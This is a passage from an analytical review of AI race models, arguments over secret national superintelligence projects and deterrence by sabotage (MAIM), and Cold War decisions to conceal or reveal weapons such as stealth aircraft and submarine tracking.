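For AI, much would depend on whether progress comes from spending more on known methods or from unpredictable discoveries. If it comes from spending, leads would be decisive and the argument for secrecy would be stronger. A government could also misjudge which situation it is in. Emery-Xu and his co-authors warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress could increase the risk, because a state that overestimates how decisive its lead will be has more reason to cut corners.

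They illustrate their results with four historical cases, one for each combination of close or distant rivals and public or private information. They present the American satellite programme, which sped up after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, as a close race with public information. The American missile build-up of the same period is their example of a state that wrongly believed it was far behind. These cases fit the model's logic, but one case per combination cannot test it. The cases mainly show faster arming, while the model is about disasters caused by neglecting safety.

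Whether states compete less when they know they are far apart also depends on how hostile they are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back a risky technology until it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap increases the risk when the rivals are very hostile. If so, showing a very hostile rival that it is far behind could lead it to take more risks.

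### When rivals can respond to each other

In the models discussed so far, each side chooses its safety level once, so information about a rival can lead a team to choose a lower level but cannot help it enforce a bargain. In two models from 2026, rivals watch and respond to each other over time, and secrecy usually makes restraint harder in both.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with remarks made at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to make enforceable. In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good. While either is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

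If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from advancing, both stop by a definite point. If each firm finds out only after a delay, a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues to put both at risk. With a long enough delay, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, although in other equilibria both stop.

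In their numerical example, racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, and endless racing becomes self-sustaining only if the news takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. Stopping is so much better than racing that even a small chance of a response in time makes stopping worthwhile. The firms also know exactly how great the danger is, unlike governments racing to build AI.

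Doubt about whether a rival would ever stop does more damage. If each firm thinks the other very probably won't stop, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. Increasing transparency can at first make this problem worse. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being willing to stop. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to reach its rival, there is still an equilibrium in which two willing firms stop together. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, neither ever stops, because faster news means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither goes first. Once news takes less than about 0.6 units, going first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will follow quickly.

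In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm's top speed, and the danger begins when the leading AI gets ahead of it. The firms could avoid the danger by advancing only as fast as safety research. However, each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its model after a fixed lag, so a firm could secretly work at full speed during that lag. If safety research advances at half that speed and the lag is a year, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed work. Its rival can then race too, but cannot catch up.

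How much this matters depends on the rate of disasters once AI has advanced beyond safety research. If the rate is low, the firms race even without a lag. If it is high, they can sustain restraint however long the lag is. At rates in between, they can sustain restraint only if the lag is short enough.

For example, suppose safety research advances at half of full speed, the discount rate is 3, and profits grow at a rate of 2 with a firm's own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's. Under the formulas, lasting restraint is then impossible at disaster rates below 0.5 and possible with any lag at rates of 1 or more. Between those rates, the longest lag that allows restraint rises from 0.04 units of time at a disaster rate of 0.55 to 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the danger is only just great enough to make restraint worthwhile.

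Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The lag before rivals learn of progress is likely to be a bigger problem for states, because a firm has to release a product to earn money from it, while a military system can enter service without rivals learning what it can do.

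### What the models leave out

In these models, teams do not know how far a rival has got, but they know who is in the race. Governments may not know even that. Rivals do not respond to a programme they know nothing about, but if they suspect one, secrecy can lead them to race against a programme that is failing or does not exist. In a 1947 Newsweek article quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would not succeed in building one. Allowing for this uncertainty strengthens the case for secrecy if a programme can stay completely hidden, and the case for openness if rivals already suspect it.

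The 2013 model also leaves out false alarms, because whatever the teams know in it is true. Suppose a team with a capability of 1.2 is completely safe because it knows its rival is at 0.2. If a mistaken intelligence report puts the rival at 1.0, the team cuts its safety level to 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster in a race it would have won anyway. Underestimating the rival would instead make the team more careful about safety. But planners who prepare for the worst are more likely to act on the alarming report, and secrecy makes such reports harder to disprove.

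The secretive condition in the 2013 model also assumes that both teams know the full range of capabilities a rival might have. If both instead wrongly believed that no team could have a capability below 0.6, a team at 1.2 that knew only its own capability would lower its safety level from 0.6 to 0.3. The possibility of such mistakes weakens the case for secrecy, because a team can become more reckless without learning anything true about its rival.

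Espionage weakens that case further, because the models assume that secrets are kept. Suppose the team with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6, believing its rival doesn't know this. The rival has a capability of 1.0 and a spy who reports the leader's plans. It can win by setting its own safety level just under 0.4, which raises the risk of disaster from 40% to about 60%. That is still below the 80% risk in an open race between them, but a leader that expects spies would also cut its own precautions. Spies also steal technology. Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite an estimate that espionage sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two, and such a theft can turn a comfortable lead into a close race.

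In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality two armed forces could both deploy unreliable AI. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also examine a version in which the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety. The risk of disaster is higher in this version under all three information conditions, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions.

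None of these models lets a team learn from another team's safety work. In practice, a secret programme cannot easily warn others about a fault it has found or ask outsiders to check its tests. Adding shared safety findings to the models would therefore generally strengthen the case for openness. The exception is a finding that also improves performance, since sharing it could help a trailing team catch up and make the race more dangerous.

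A leader might still share discoveries as part of a bargain like the one Stafford and Trager model in *The IAEA Solution*, where the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader gives it other technical discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether the bargain prevents a race depends on how far ahead the leader is. Rivals that hide their progress would have trouble judging the gap between them, and so whether such a bargain would work.

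## Arguments about secret projects to build superhuman AI

The models of technology races leave out what a government would do if it believed a rival was close to superintelligence and thought it could stop the project by sabotage or force. No government has faced that choice, so the case for or against a secret project rests on arguments about how states would behave. Most of these arguments assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other state. Nobody can yet check that assumption.

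### The case for a closed national project

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The same year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that China could still build it first. He added that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of that lead to work on safety.

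Secrecy would help such a project by keeping its technology from rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that racers have a motive to hide their work because competitors could otherwise copy important research ideas. If they did, the project's lead would give it neither dominance nor time to work on safety.

Secrecy would also preserve surprise. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes weapons that advanced AI might make possible, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure or a method of locating its missile submarines. A rival with enough warning could prepare countermeasures or attack first.

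A secret AGI project relies on surprise, so it does best if the rival suspects nothing. Its supporters therefore cannot also count on it to deter anyone while the work is under way, and the "black curtain" argument does not apply.

Both benefits are uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. They place the companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the highest level withstands a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They also question whether a small lead would be decisive. An AI that could overwhelm a country that had only today's systems might not overwhelm one whose systems were only slightly less advanced than the AI itself.

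Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on China's reaction. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would not start a preventive war while the United States was building superintelligence. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules, or disarm China and overthrow its government with acceptable losses.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to react much sooner. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to stop the project, because it threatens the state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of the AI. If the rival keeps control, it may dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI may endanger everyone.

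The watching state would start with espionage to learn what to attack. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for instance by blackmailing an insider to tamper with the training data. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the cooling systems or nearby power plants, then bomb the data centres. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think a state could not protect a project to build superhuman AI from every kind of sabotage. Putting a huge data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and make it very hard to add chips later. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. A state that understood this would not attempt the project, because it would expect to lose its investment if even one rival was worried enough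 to disable it.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, which is a prediction about how those powers would act. Their precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment, but it was meant to damage a programme in secret, not to deter one by threatening it.

The whole scheme depends on rivals being able to see each other's projects. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a project costs 20 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. Let d be the chance that a rival detects it in time and s the chance that sabotage then stops it. If losing the project is the only penalty, the state holds back when

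(1 − d × s) × 100 ≤ 20, so d × s ≥ 0.8.

If sabotage works nine times in ten, the rival must have at least an 89% chance of detecting the project for MAIM to deter it. If success is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that sabotage works must reach 0.98, so even certain detection would not be enough at that sabotage success rate. MAIM therefore allows less secrecy as the value of success rises.

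Poor visibility also creates the opposite danger, that a state will attack a project that is harmless or does not exist. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that rumours alone could make states fear that a rival was about to gamble on superintelligence. They want governments to be able to tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that runs consumer services, and suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. They reject a closed national project because a compound in the American desert would be "easily observed by satellite", would alarm China and would be open to attack.

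MAIM also needs some secrecy. Training an advanced model is unpredictable even without interference, which helps a saboteur avoid detection. But if a government blames its own engineers for a failed training run, it does not learn that a rival is willing to stop it. The rival would also struggle to prove its ability in advance without revealing the software flaws it relies on. States could announce a general readiness to sabotage, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend, but other states would find the announcement hard to verify.

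### Objections to MAIM

Lonergan doubts that a state could deter a rival from developing superintelligence. To make a clear threat, the state would have to say what it forbids, and nobody can describe a future superintelligence precisely or name reliable signs that a rival is about to reach it. MAIM also assumes that there is a definite threshold and that a state which crosses it will quickly put the AI to military use. And if states all believe that superintelligence would bring an enormous advantage, there may be no threat severe enough to make one of them give it up.

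Lonergan gives a partial answer to this objection. A state could threaten what AI development needs, such as electricity, data centres and advanced chips, which are easier to identify than an AI's level of intelligence. However, civilian AI needs them too, so the state would still have to judge which projects were dangerous. Lonergan considers it more realistic to deter particular military uses of AI. That would suit most weapons, but if the first use of superintelligence were decisive, any response would come too late.

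Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM could work only for a time. Better algorithms, better chips and methods for spreading training over many sites would eventually let developers advance without huge data centres, so sabotage would have no obvious target. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect the standoff to last for decades either. They want states to use the time to improve transparency and agree on verification.

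Security could also improve enough to make sabotage fail. A government-backed project might use many AI systems to find and fix flaws in its own software. If neither spies nor hackers could get in, a rival that had planned to start with covert sabotage would have to start with a missile strike, which is an act of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that hides its most advanced work, so its rival guesses wrongly which data centre is training the new system. The rival strikes the wrong site and risks a nuclear war without stopping the project.

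Deterrence also requires both sides to hold similar beliefs about superintelligence. A government that does not think superintelligence is dangerous or decisive will not expect anyone to attack a data centre over it, so it may go ahead with a project without realising the risk.

Even so, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not dismiss deterrence. It might delay the most dangerous systems while researchers worked on safety, and an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation. They say they cannot determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the higher risk. Their objections weaken the claim that MAIM would work when AI projects are secret more than the broader idea of slowing AI by threat, because a rival that could inspect the data centres would be less likely to target the wrong one.

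### The beliefs behind a race

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs that justify a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves. It follows that a rival will see an American project as a threat to its survival and will have reason to attack before the project is finished.

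Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. China might believe it was likely to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Or the United States might hide its progress, which they consider unlikely to work.

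Espionage makes the position worse. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps up and the American lead disappears. If they cannot, China may resort to force. Spies might also learn that the project was about to succeed without managing to copy the model. Such partial secrecy would protect the technology but give China both the motive and the evidence for an attack.

Another premise of the argument is that governments want security above all. A government that wanted to dominate others for its own sake would have a reason to race even if nobody else was racing. Katzke and Futerman set this case aside because the advocates they answer present the race as self-defence.

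They call the resulting situation a trust dilemma: each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. In their illustrative numbers, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. So a state should hold back if

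10p ≥ 1 + p, so p ≥ 1/9.

An 11% chance that the rival is holding back would be enough to make restraint the better choice. If the payoff from mutual restraint were only 3, the required chance would rise to 50%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still prevent a race, if the dangers of racing are as great as they believe.

The case for racing depends on whether a state would rather win alone than see everyone hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at one point value these two outcomes at 3 each, a race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. With those values, a state that has any doubt about whether its rival will hold back does better to race. They ask readers to rely only on the order of the numbers, but the order is enough to produce this result. They suggest making restraint safer through cooperation, which they expect to bring further benefits,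 and perhaps through deterrence.

*The Manhattan Trap* gives another example, in which secrecy could lead a cautious government to build superintelligence. The United States believes that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If China could show that the chance was only 5%, the United States would do better to wait. Secrecy would prevent China from showing this, even if it had no project to hide.

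### Fear of war and the uses of doubt

Rendall and his co-authors describe other ways a race could lead to war. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer systems, so both sides would expect to win. Weaker states might be tempted to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Because many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, an AI race could also make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

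They are less sure about a deliberate attack on an AI programme, partly because cyberattacks might not eliminate it. But they think clear evidence of runaway self-improvement could provoke an attack even on a nuclear power. This is a point in favour of secrecy, because a project that could hide its progress would also hide the evidence most likely to provoke an attack. But if the secret came out late, the rival would have very little time to find out what was happening before deciding whether to strike.

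Drexler's argument that lasting uncertainty favours cooperation comes closest to a defence of ambiguity. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he also describes growing confidence about who will win as dangerous. A side that believed, rightly or wrongly, that it was losing for good might consider a nuclear explosion high above its rival's coast, which would wreck data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing people.

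Some of the doubts Drexler lists are about what an adversary has built, stolen or found out, and secrecy adds to them. But he proposes a system of mutual verification rather than more secrecy. States could still conceal some details, so that each could confirm the limits on the other's weapons without learning how they work. He also warns that what one country considers acceptable ambiguity may look like deception to another.

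His argument also poses a problem for MAIM. He says states do not know whether a cyberattack could decisively cripple AI infrastructure. If he is right, a government might hesitate to bid for dominance because sabotage could succeed, but its rival could not be confident that sabotage would stop the bid.

Doubt of this kind restrains a government only if it focuses on its own chances of failing. If it focuses instead on the chance that its rival will succeed, the same doubt may lead it to speed up. Drexler gives good reasons to think restraint would be wiser, but he cannot show that governments would choose it.

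### Safety behind closed doors

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that secret development is less safe because fewer people can find faults. Outside researchers cannot test a system they do not know about, and the people inside the project may share blind spots or have careers that depend on its success.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that finding a fault is of little use unless the developers can stop. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a system has become too dangerous to develop further or release. A team racing an unseen rival may feel unable to act on the results. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

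Before the Manhattan Project's first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and his co-authors contrast this with an AI race, in which they suggest that officials who feared defeat might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of the AI. The Manhattan Project was also secret, so secrecy does not always produce recklessness. But its scientists could calculate the physical risk, while nobody has a comparable method for superintelligence.

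Katzke and Futerman warn that a secret project would give enormous power to the few people who ran it, making a coup easier even in a democracy. Rendall and his co-authors expect that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the public to debate the risks.

Supporters of a closed project can reply that openness would give dangerous technology to less careful developers. *Racing to the Precipice* also identified conditions in which teams take fewer risks if they cannot see each other's progress, though its model leaves out the possibility that outsiders find faults. The reply justifies protecting an AI system's weights, but not hiding the results of safety tests. Hendrycks and his co-authors want both strict security for weights and inspections.

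A government could also share safety methods with a rival while keeping the rest of its programme secret. Rendall and his co-authors mention that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They argue that countries have a similar interest in sharing ways to control AI, since no state would benefit if its rival lost control of a superintelligence.

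### How long a project could stay hidden

Katzke and Futerman expect a project on this scale to be discovered. Satellites could detect its huge data centres during construction, and foreign intelligence services could track its chip purchases and the movements of leading researchers. Soviet spies obtained secrets even from the Manhattan Project.

Staff would be another weakness. Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging app Slack would be enough to let someone spy on most AI companies. They also point out that many of the researchers an American project would need are Chinese nationals. A government could cut the project off from outside networks and watch its staff closely, but Katzke and Futerman think this might drive away talented people. Concentrating the work in one guarded place would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

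These arguments are more convincing about whether a project exists than about how far it has progressed. A company that already runs large data centres for its customers could switch some of them to secret research without building anything new, and the sites would look much the same in satellite images. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people would need to know about the project. An employee who spoke out might have trouble persuading anyone, because AI companies and their critics often make dramatic claims.

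The physical evidence may also become weaker. Katzke and Futerman concede that a project would be harder to detect if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power. Rendall and his co-authors expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Rivals might therefore see a project being built for years but miss its last and most important months of progress. This would be bad for MAIM, since rivals would know which sites to fear but not when to act.

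Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that developers were releasing the weights of many advanced models. Both would be unlikely in an all-out race. Rendall and his co-authors wrote in October 2026 that they did not yet see the level of secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race. The lack of visible signs of a secret project is reasonable evidence against a large new construction programme, but much weaker evidence against secret work in existing data centres.

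## Cold War decisions to hide or reveal new weapons

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has a Doomsday Machine that will automatically destroy all life on Earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. The machine fails to deter an attack because the Soviet ambassador mentions it only after a rogue American general has ordered one.

The Soviet Union later built something similar, the Perimeter system, which was designed to ensure retaliation even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020) notes that Moscow did not disclose it for some time. This secrecy did less harm to deterrence than the secrecy in the fictional case, because the United States already knew that the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons. But the enemy that Perimeter could have deterred, one hoping to prevent retaliation by killing the leadership,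 would not have known that its plan might fail. The system may still have been useful in secret, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow have less reason to launch their missiles on an unconfirmed warning.

### When a secret is worth giving up

Unlike the Doomsday Machine, which would still have worked after being announced, clandestine capabilities usually depend on a weakness that the enemy can repair once it learns of them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of an alleged American programme to make North Korean missiles fail through cyber and electronic attacks. North Korea could defeat these attacks if it found and fixed the flaws they exploited.

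*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that a state is more likely to reveal a clandestine military capability if it could replace the capability and if its rival would struggle to respond. Long explained the reasoning on the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). The table combines his explanation with examples from Green and Long's work.

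| | Rival could fix the weakness quickly | Rival would need a long time to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| State has no other way to do the job | Hide it (Canopy Wing; submarine tracking in the 1960s) | Depends on the case |
| State has other ways to do the job | Depends on the case | Reveal it (radio intercepts in 1983) |

Canopy Wing is known from East German intelligence sources, which described it as an American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. It could have given the United States a great advantage in a war, but the Soviets could probably have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily once they learned of them, so the United States had good reason to keep it secret.

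The United States made the opposite choice after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique. The Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures and encryption, and their air defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul. The disclosure gave the United States a propaganda victory, which is different from deterring an attack.

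Long also distinguishes between war, crisis and peacetime. In a major war, a state will use the weapons it has. In a crisis, it might reveal a weapon to make the rival back down, but the rival could then repair its weakness and revive the dispute two years later. Long therefore sees most value in revealing capabilities in peacetime, when a state can influence what its rival builds.

### Tracking Soviet missile submarines

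Green and Long's main case is the American effort to find Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. *Cold War Cat and Mouse, Part I* describes how satellites could spot submarines preparing for sea. Networks of underwater listening devices off northern Norway and between Greenland, Iceland and Britain then tracked them as they left, and American attack submarines tried to follow them on patrol. The trailing was so sensitive that until the late 1970s even top-secret Navy papers did not mention it.

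In the 1960s, both of Green and Long's conditions favoured hiding the US ability to track Soviet submarines. According to Long, the United States had few other ways to get such good warning of Soviet preparations for a major war, and it expected the Soviets to easily fix the weakness it was exploiting if they understood it. But John Walker and other spies in the US Navy gave the secret away. The Soviets responded by building missiles with much longer ranges, so their submarines could stay closer to home, where Soviet forces could protect them. The United States needed years to recover some of its ability to track them.

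Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's work in *Article Review 145*, gives a somewhat different explanation. He says that better Western submarine-hunting drove the Soviet boats closer to home, and that longer-range missiles let the Soviets follow their long-standing preference for defence. The leak may therefore have hastened a change that was likely anyway.

Either way, Long describes the Soviets responding by changing what they built. He does not say whether discovering the threat also made them more cautious about going to war. The change may still have made war less likely, because a government that believes its missile submarines are safe has less reason to use them early in a crisis.

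By the 1980s, the United States had regained much of its advantage and discussed it more openly, including in testimony to Congress. American officials had become confident that the Soviets would have great difficulty building truly quiet submarines, no matter how much they knew. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a "mountain" of American military and industrial strength that was too high to climb.

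Long thinks this was fairly effective. If so, it is evidence that disclosure can reduce one arms-race risk, faster arming, by discouraging a rival from competing. It is not evidence that disclosure prevented an attack. The policymaker's account is also better evidence of what American officials wanted the Soviets to conclude than of what the Soviets did conclude.

### Stealth aircraft

The United States hid different facts about stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, for different lengths of time. According to Mahnken, the idea leaked within a year of the first concept studies, when the magazine Aviation Week reported in June 1975 that the Pentagon was funding work on such an aircraft. In 1977, test aircraft began flying against radars, including real Soviet equipment, and proved almost undetectable.

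In August 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing a technology that significantly altered the military balance. The Pentagon did not disclose that it was building a combat aircraft, the F-117. The F-117 entered service in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not unveil it until November 1988. Twelve days later, the Pentagon displayed the larger B-2 stealth bomber in public.

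Domestic politics affected both announcements. Brown's announcement helped deflect criticism of President Carter for cancelling another bomber, the B-1, though the stealth programme would also soon have needed a budget too large to hide. The Reagan administration had accused Carter of using stealth to win votes, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to make its own announcement. This makes it harder to attribute the dates to a careful judgement about deterrence.

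Secrecy also had drawbacks. It added perhaps 10–15% to the price of the B-2. In 1986, the Air Force nearly used the F-117 against Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not want to reveal that it existed. Secrecy can also make a weapon less effective. Mahnken gives the example of an early French machine gun, which made little difference in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 because the army had kept it too secret to work out how best to use it. Green and Long report that even in classified American wargames, organisers sometimes did not explain secret capabilities, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust", and just told players to trust that they would work.

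#### How Soviet air defence responded

According to Mahnken, once the F-117 entered service, the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8% a year to pay for new radars, missiles and interceptor aircraft. The Pentagon did not admit that the F-117 existed until five years after its deployment. If the Soviets were responding to stealth, secrecy about the F-117 did not prevent them from arming faster.

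However, the Soviet Union had reasons besides stealth to spend more on air defence. The Reagan administration had revived the B-1 bomber in 1981 and was building it openly. The Soviet Union had also long spent heavily on air defence, which took about 15% of its military budget even after intercontinental missiles arrived.

The extra spending did not produce an effective defence against stealth. A 1985 American intelligence estimate predicted that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable for at least another decade, because existing sensors were limited and Soviet weapons development was slow. In a 1988 assessment quoted by Green and Long, the CIA found that knowing about stealth had helped the Soviets anticipate the threat and possibly focus their research, but saw no evidence of a system to counter it.

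American officials had unusually good information about how fast the Soviets could respond. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. The United States also allegedly fed the Soviets misleading technical information about stealth. Green and Long think this information probably contained enough truth to convince the Soviets the threat was real without helping them counter it. Feeding them such information was a way to make a partial disclosure believable, but it required knowing what Soviet spies were looking for.

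Some American officials regarded Soviet spending on air defence as a success for the United States. Weinberger claimed in 1987 that America's ability to enter Soviet airspace had forced the Soviets to spend the equivalent of more than $120 billion defending it. Officials hoped this would leave the Soviets less money for offensive weapons. Critics of secret programmes would call this a harmful arms race, but Weinberger saw it as part of the benefit. Mahnken doubts that the United States could afford to compete with China in the same way, because the Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one.

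There is less evidence that stealth prevented an attack. George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, said that "there's no deterrence in a black program", and Green and Long claim only that partial disclosure may have strengthened deterrence. In War on the Rocks, Mahnken counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 in November 1988 as a successful use of disclosure against the Soviet Union, but the Cold War ended so soon afterwards that the unveiling had little time to influence Soviet decisions.

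### The deception plan for a missile defence test

American officials also planned to convince the Soviets that the United States had a capability it did not yet have. In the four tests of the Homing Overlay Experiment, in 1983 and 1984, an interceptor tried to hit a target representing a missile warhead. The test directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. Mahnken's account draws on a 1994 review by the US General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress.

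In the first three tests, the interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. Before the fourth, in June 1984, the directors removed the explosive but made the target easier for the interceptor's infrared sensors to find. The interceptor really hit the target this time, but the hit was weaker evidence than it seemed that the system could stop an actual attack.

The plan was originally meant to keep the Soviets from gathering accurate information about American missile defence. It was later used to try to make them spend money on their own system and on countering the American one. The Defense Department eventually ended the deception, partly because the early misses made it hard to present the system as reliable. Officials also feared that the Soviets would lose some respect for American technology in general if they discovered the bluff.

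Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that Soviet leaders treated President Reagan's announcement of a missile defence programme as a real threat. But Mahnken offers no evidence that the deception added to their fear.

The United States sometimes influenced Soviet spending without deception. Mahnken says the Soviets developed two very expensive weapons, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile, in response to American programmes for fast, high-altitude aircraft. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft, and the Soviet weapons were poorly suited to stopping the low-flying bombers it used instead.

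### Rules for selective disclosure

Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian official, gave a rule in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." He said the Pentagon did not discuss some items in its budget because it wanted to keep them in reserve in case deterrence failed. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover a weapon that would be valuable for both purposes.

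Mahnken offers more detailed guidance. Like Green and Long, he asks how quickly a rival could counter the weapon. He also considers how much effort this would take, how important the rival thinks the weapon is, how the rival's bureaucracy would react, and whether the revealing state has another advance ready to follow it.

He then suggests several things that the United States could reveal or imply:

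- weapons that it has already deployed in secret
- new uses for existing weapons, such as firing anti-ship missiles from a B-2
- progress in fields such as autonomy that is further advanced than rivals realise
- breakthroughs that may not exist
- abandoned projects that might tempt a rival to waste money on countermeasures

Some of these suggestions are intended to make rivals spend more, which is one arms-race risk, but they could also increase the others. A rival that believed a hint about a breakthrough in autonomous weapons might rush its own into service without enough testing. Mahnken also suggests making rivals worry about the safety of their nuclear forces, so that they spend money on protecting them instead of on conventional weapons. But a government that fears losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack has more reason to use them first. Mahnken calls for a way to assess such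 risks before revealing anything.

Mahnken's work also contains a version of the "black curtain" argument, which holds that if a state repeatedly hides weapons and then unveils them, rivals may assume it has more in reserve and become more cautious. A state that never reveals anything could not build this reputation. Mahnken also recognises that a rival unaware of secret weapons might overestimate its chances of winning and start a war.

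#### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

*Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, 2024) uses a formal model to work out when a state should reveal a secret weapon during a crisis. It identifies three situations.

In the first case, one state is much stronger than its rival realises. Revealing a weapon can correct the rival's mistake without a more dangerous show of force. This works only if the rival's intelligence services notice the weapon and understand what it means.

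In the second case, the two states are about equally strong, but one is taking large risks in the hope that the other will give way. If the other state reveals a new weapon, the risk-taker may reconsider, and both sides may gain time to negotiate. However, this only works if a leader who is willing to gamble against an equally strong rival responds rationally to new information about the odds.

In the third case, a state reveals a weapon to restore its reputation after its forces have performed badly in another conflict. Jensen and his co-authors therefore expected Russia, in the years after its setbacks in Ukraine, to show off new weapons more often than the United States.

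Long is more sceptical about disclosure in a crisis because the rival can repair its weakness later. Mahnken is also sceptical, doubting that a new weapon would outweigh the political reasons for a conflict. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Jensen and colleagues see value in gaining time for negotiations, and Long accepts that a delay of a couple of years may sometimes be worth losing a capability. But if the negotiations fail, the state that revealed its weapon will face the same rival again without its secret advantage.

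Jensen and his co-authors also warn that officials tend to exaggerate threats, which can create pressure to reveal weapons too soon. Revealing them early might escalate the crisis or give the rival time to develop countermeasures.

#### Putin's weapons speech

President Vladimir Putin openly showed several new systems for delivering nuclear weapons in his annual address on 1 March 2018, using computer animations. They included Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle that Russia did not declare operational until December 2019.

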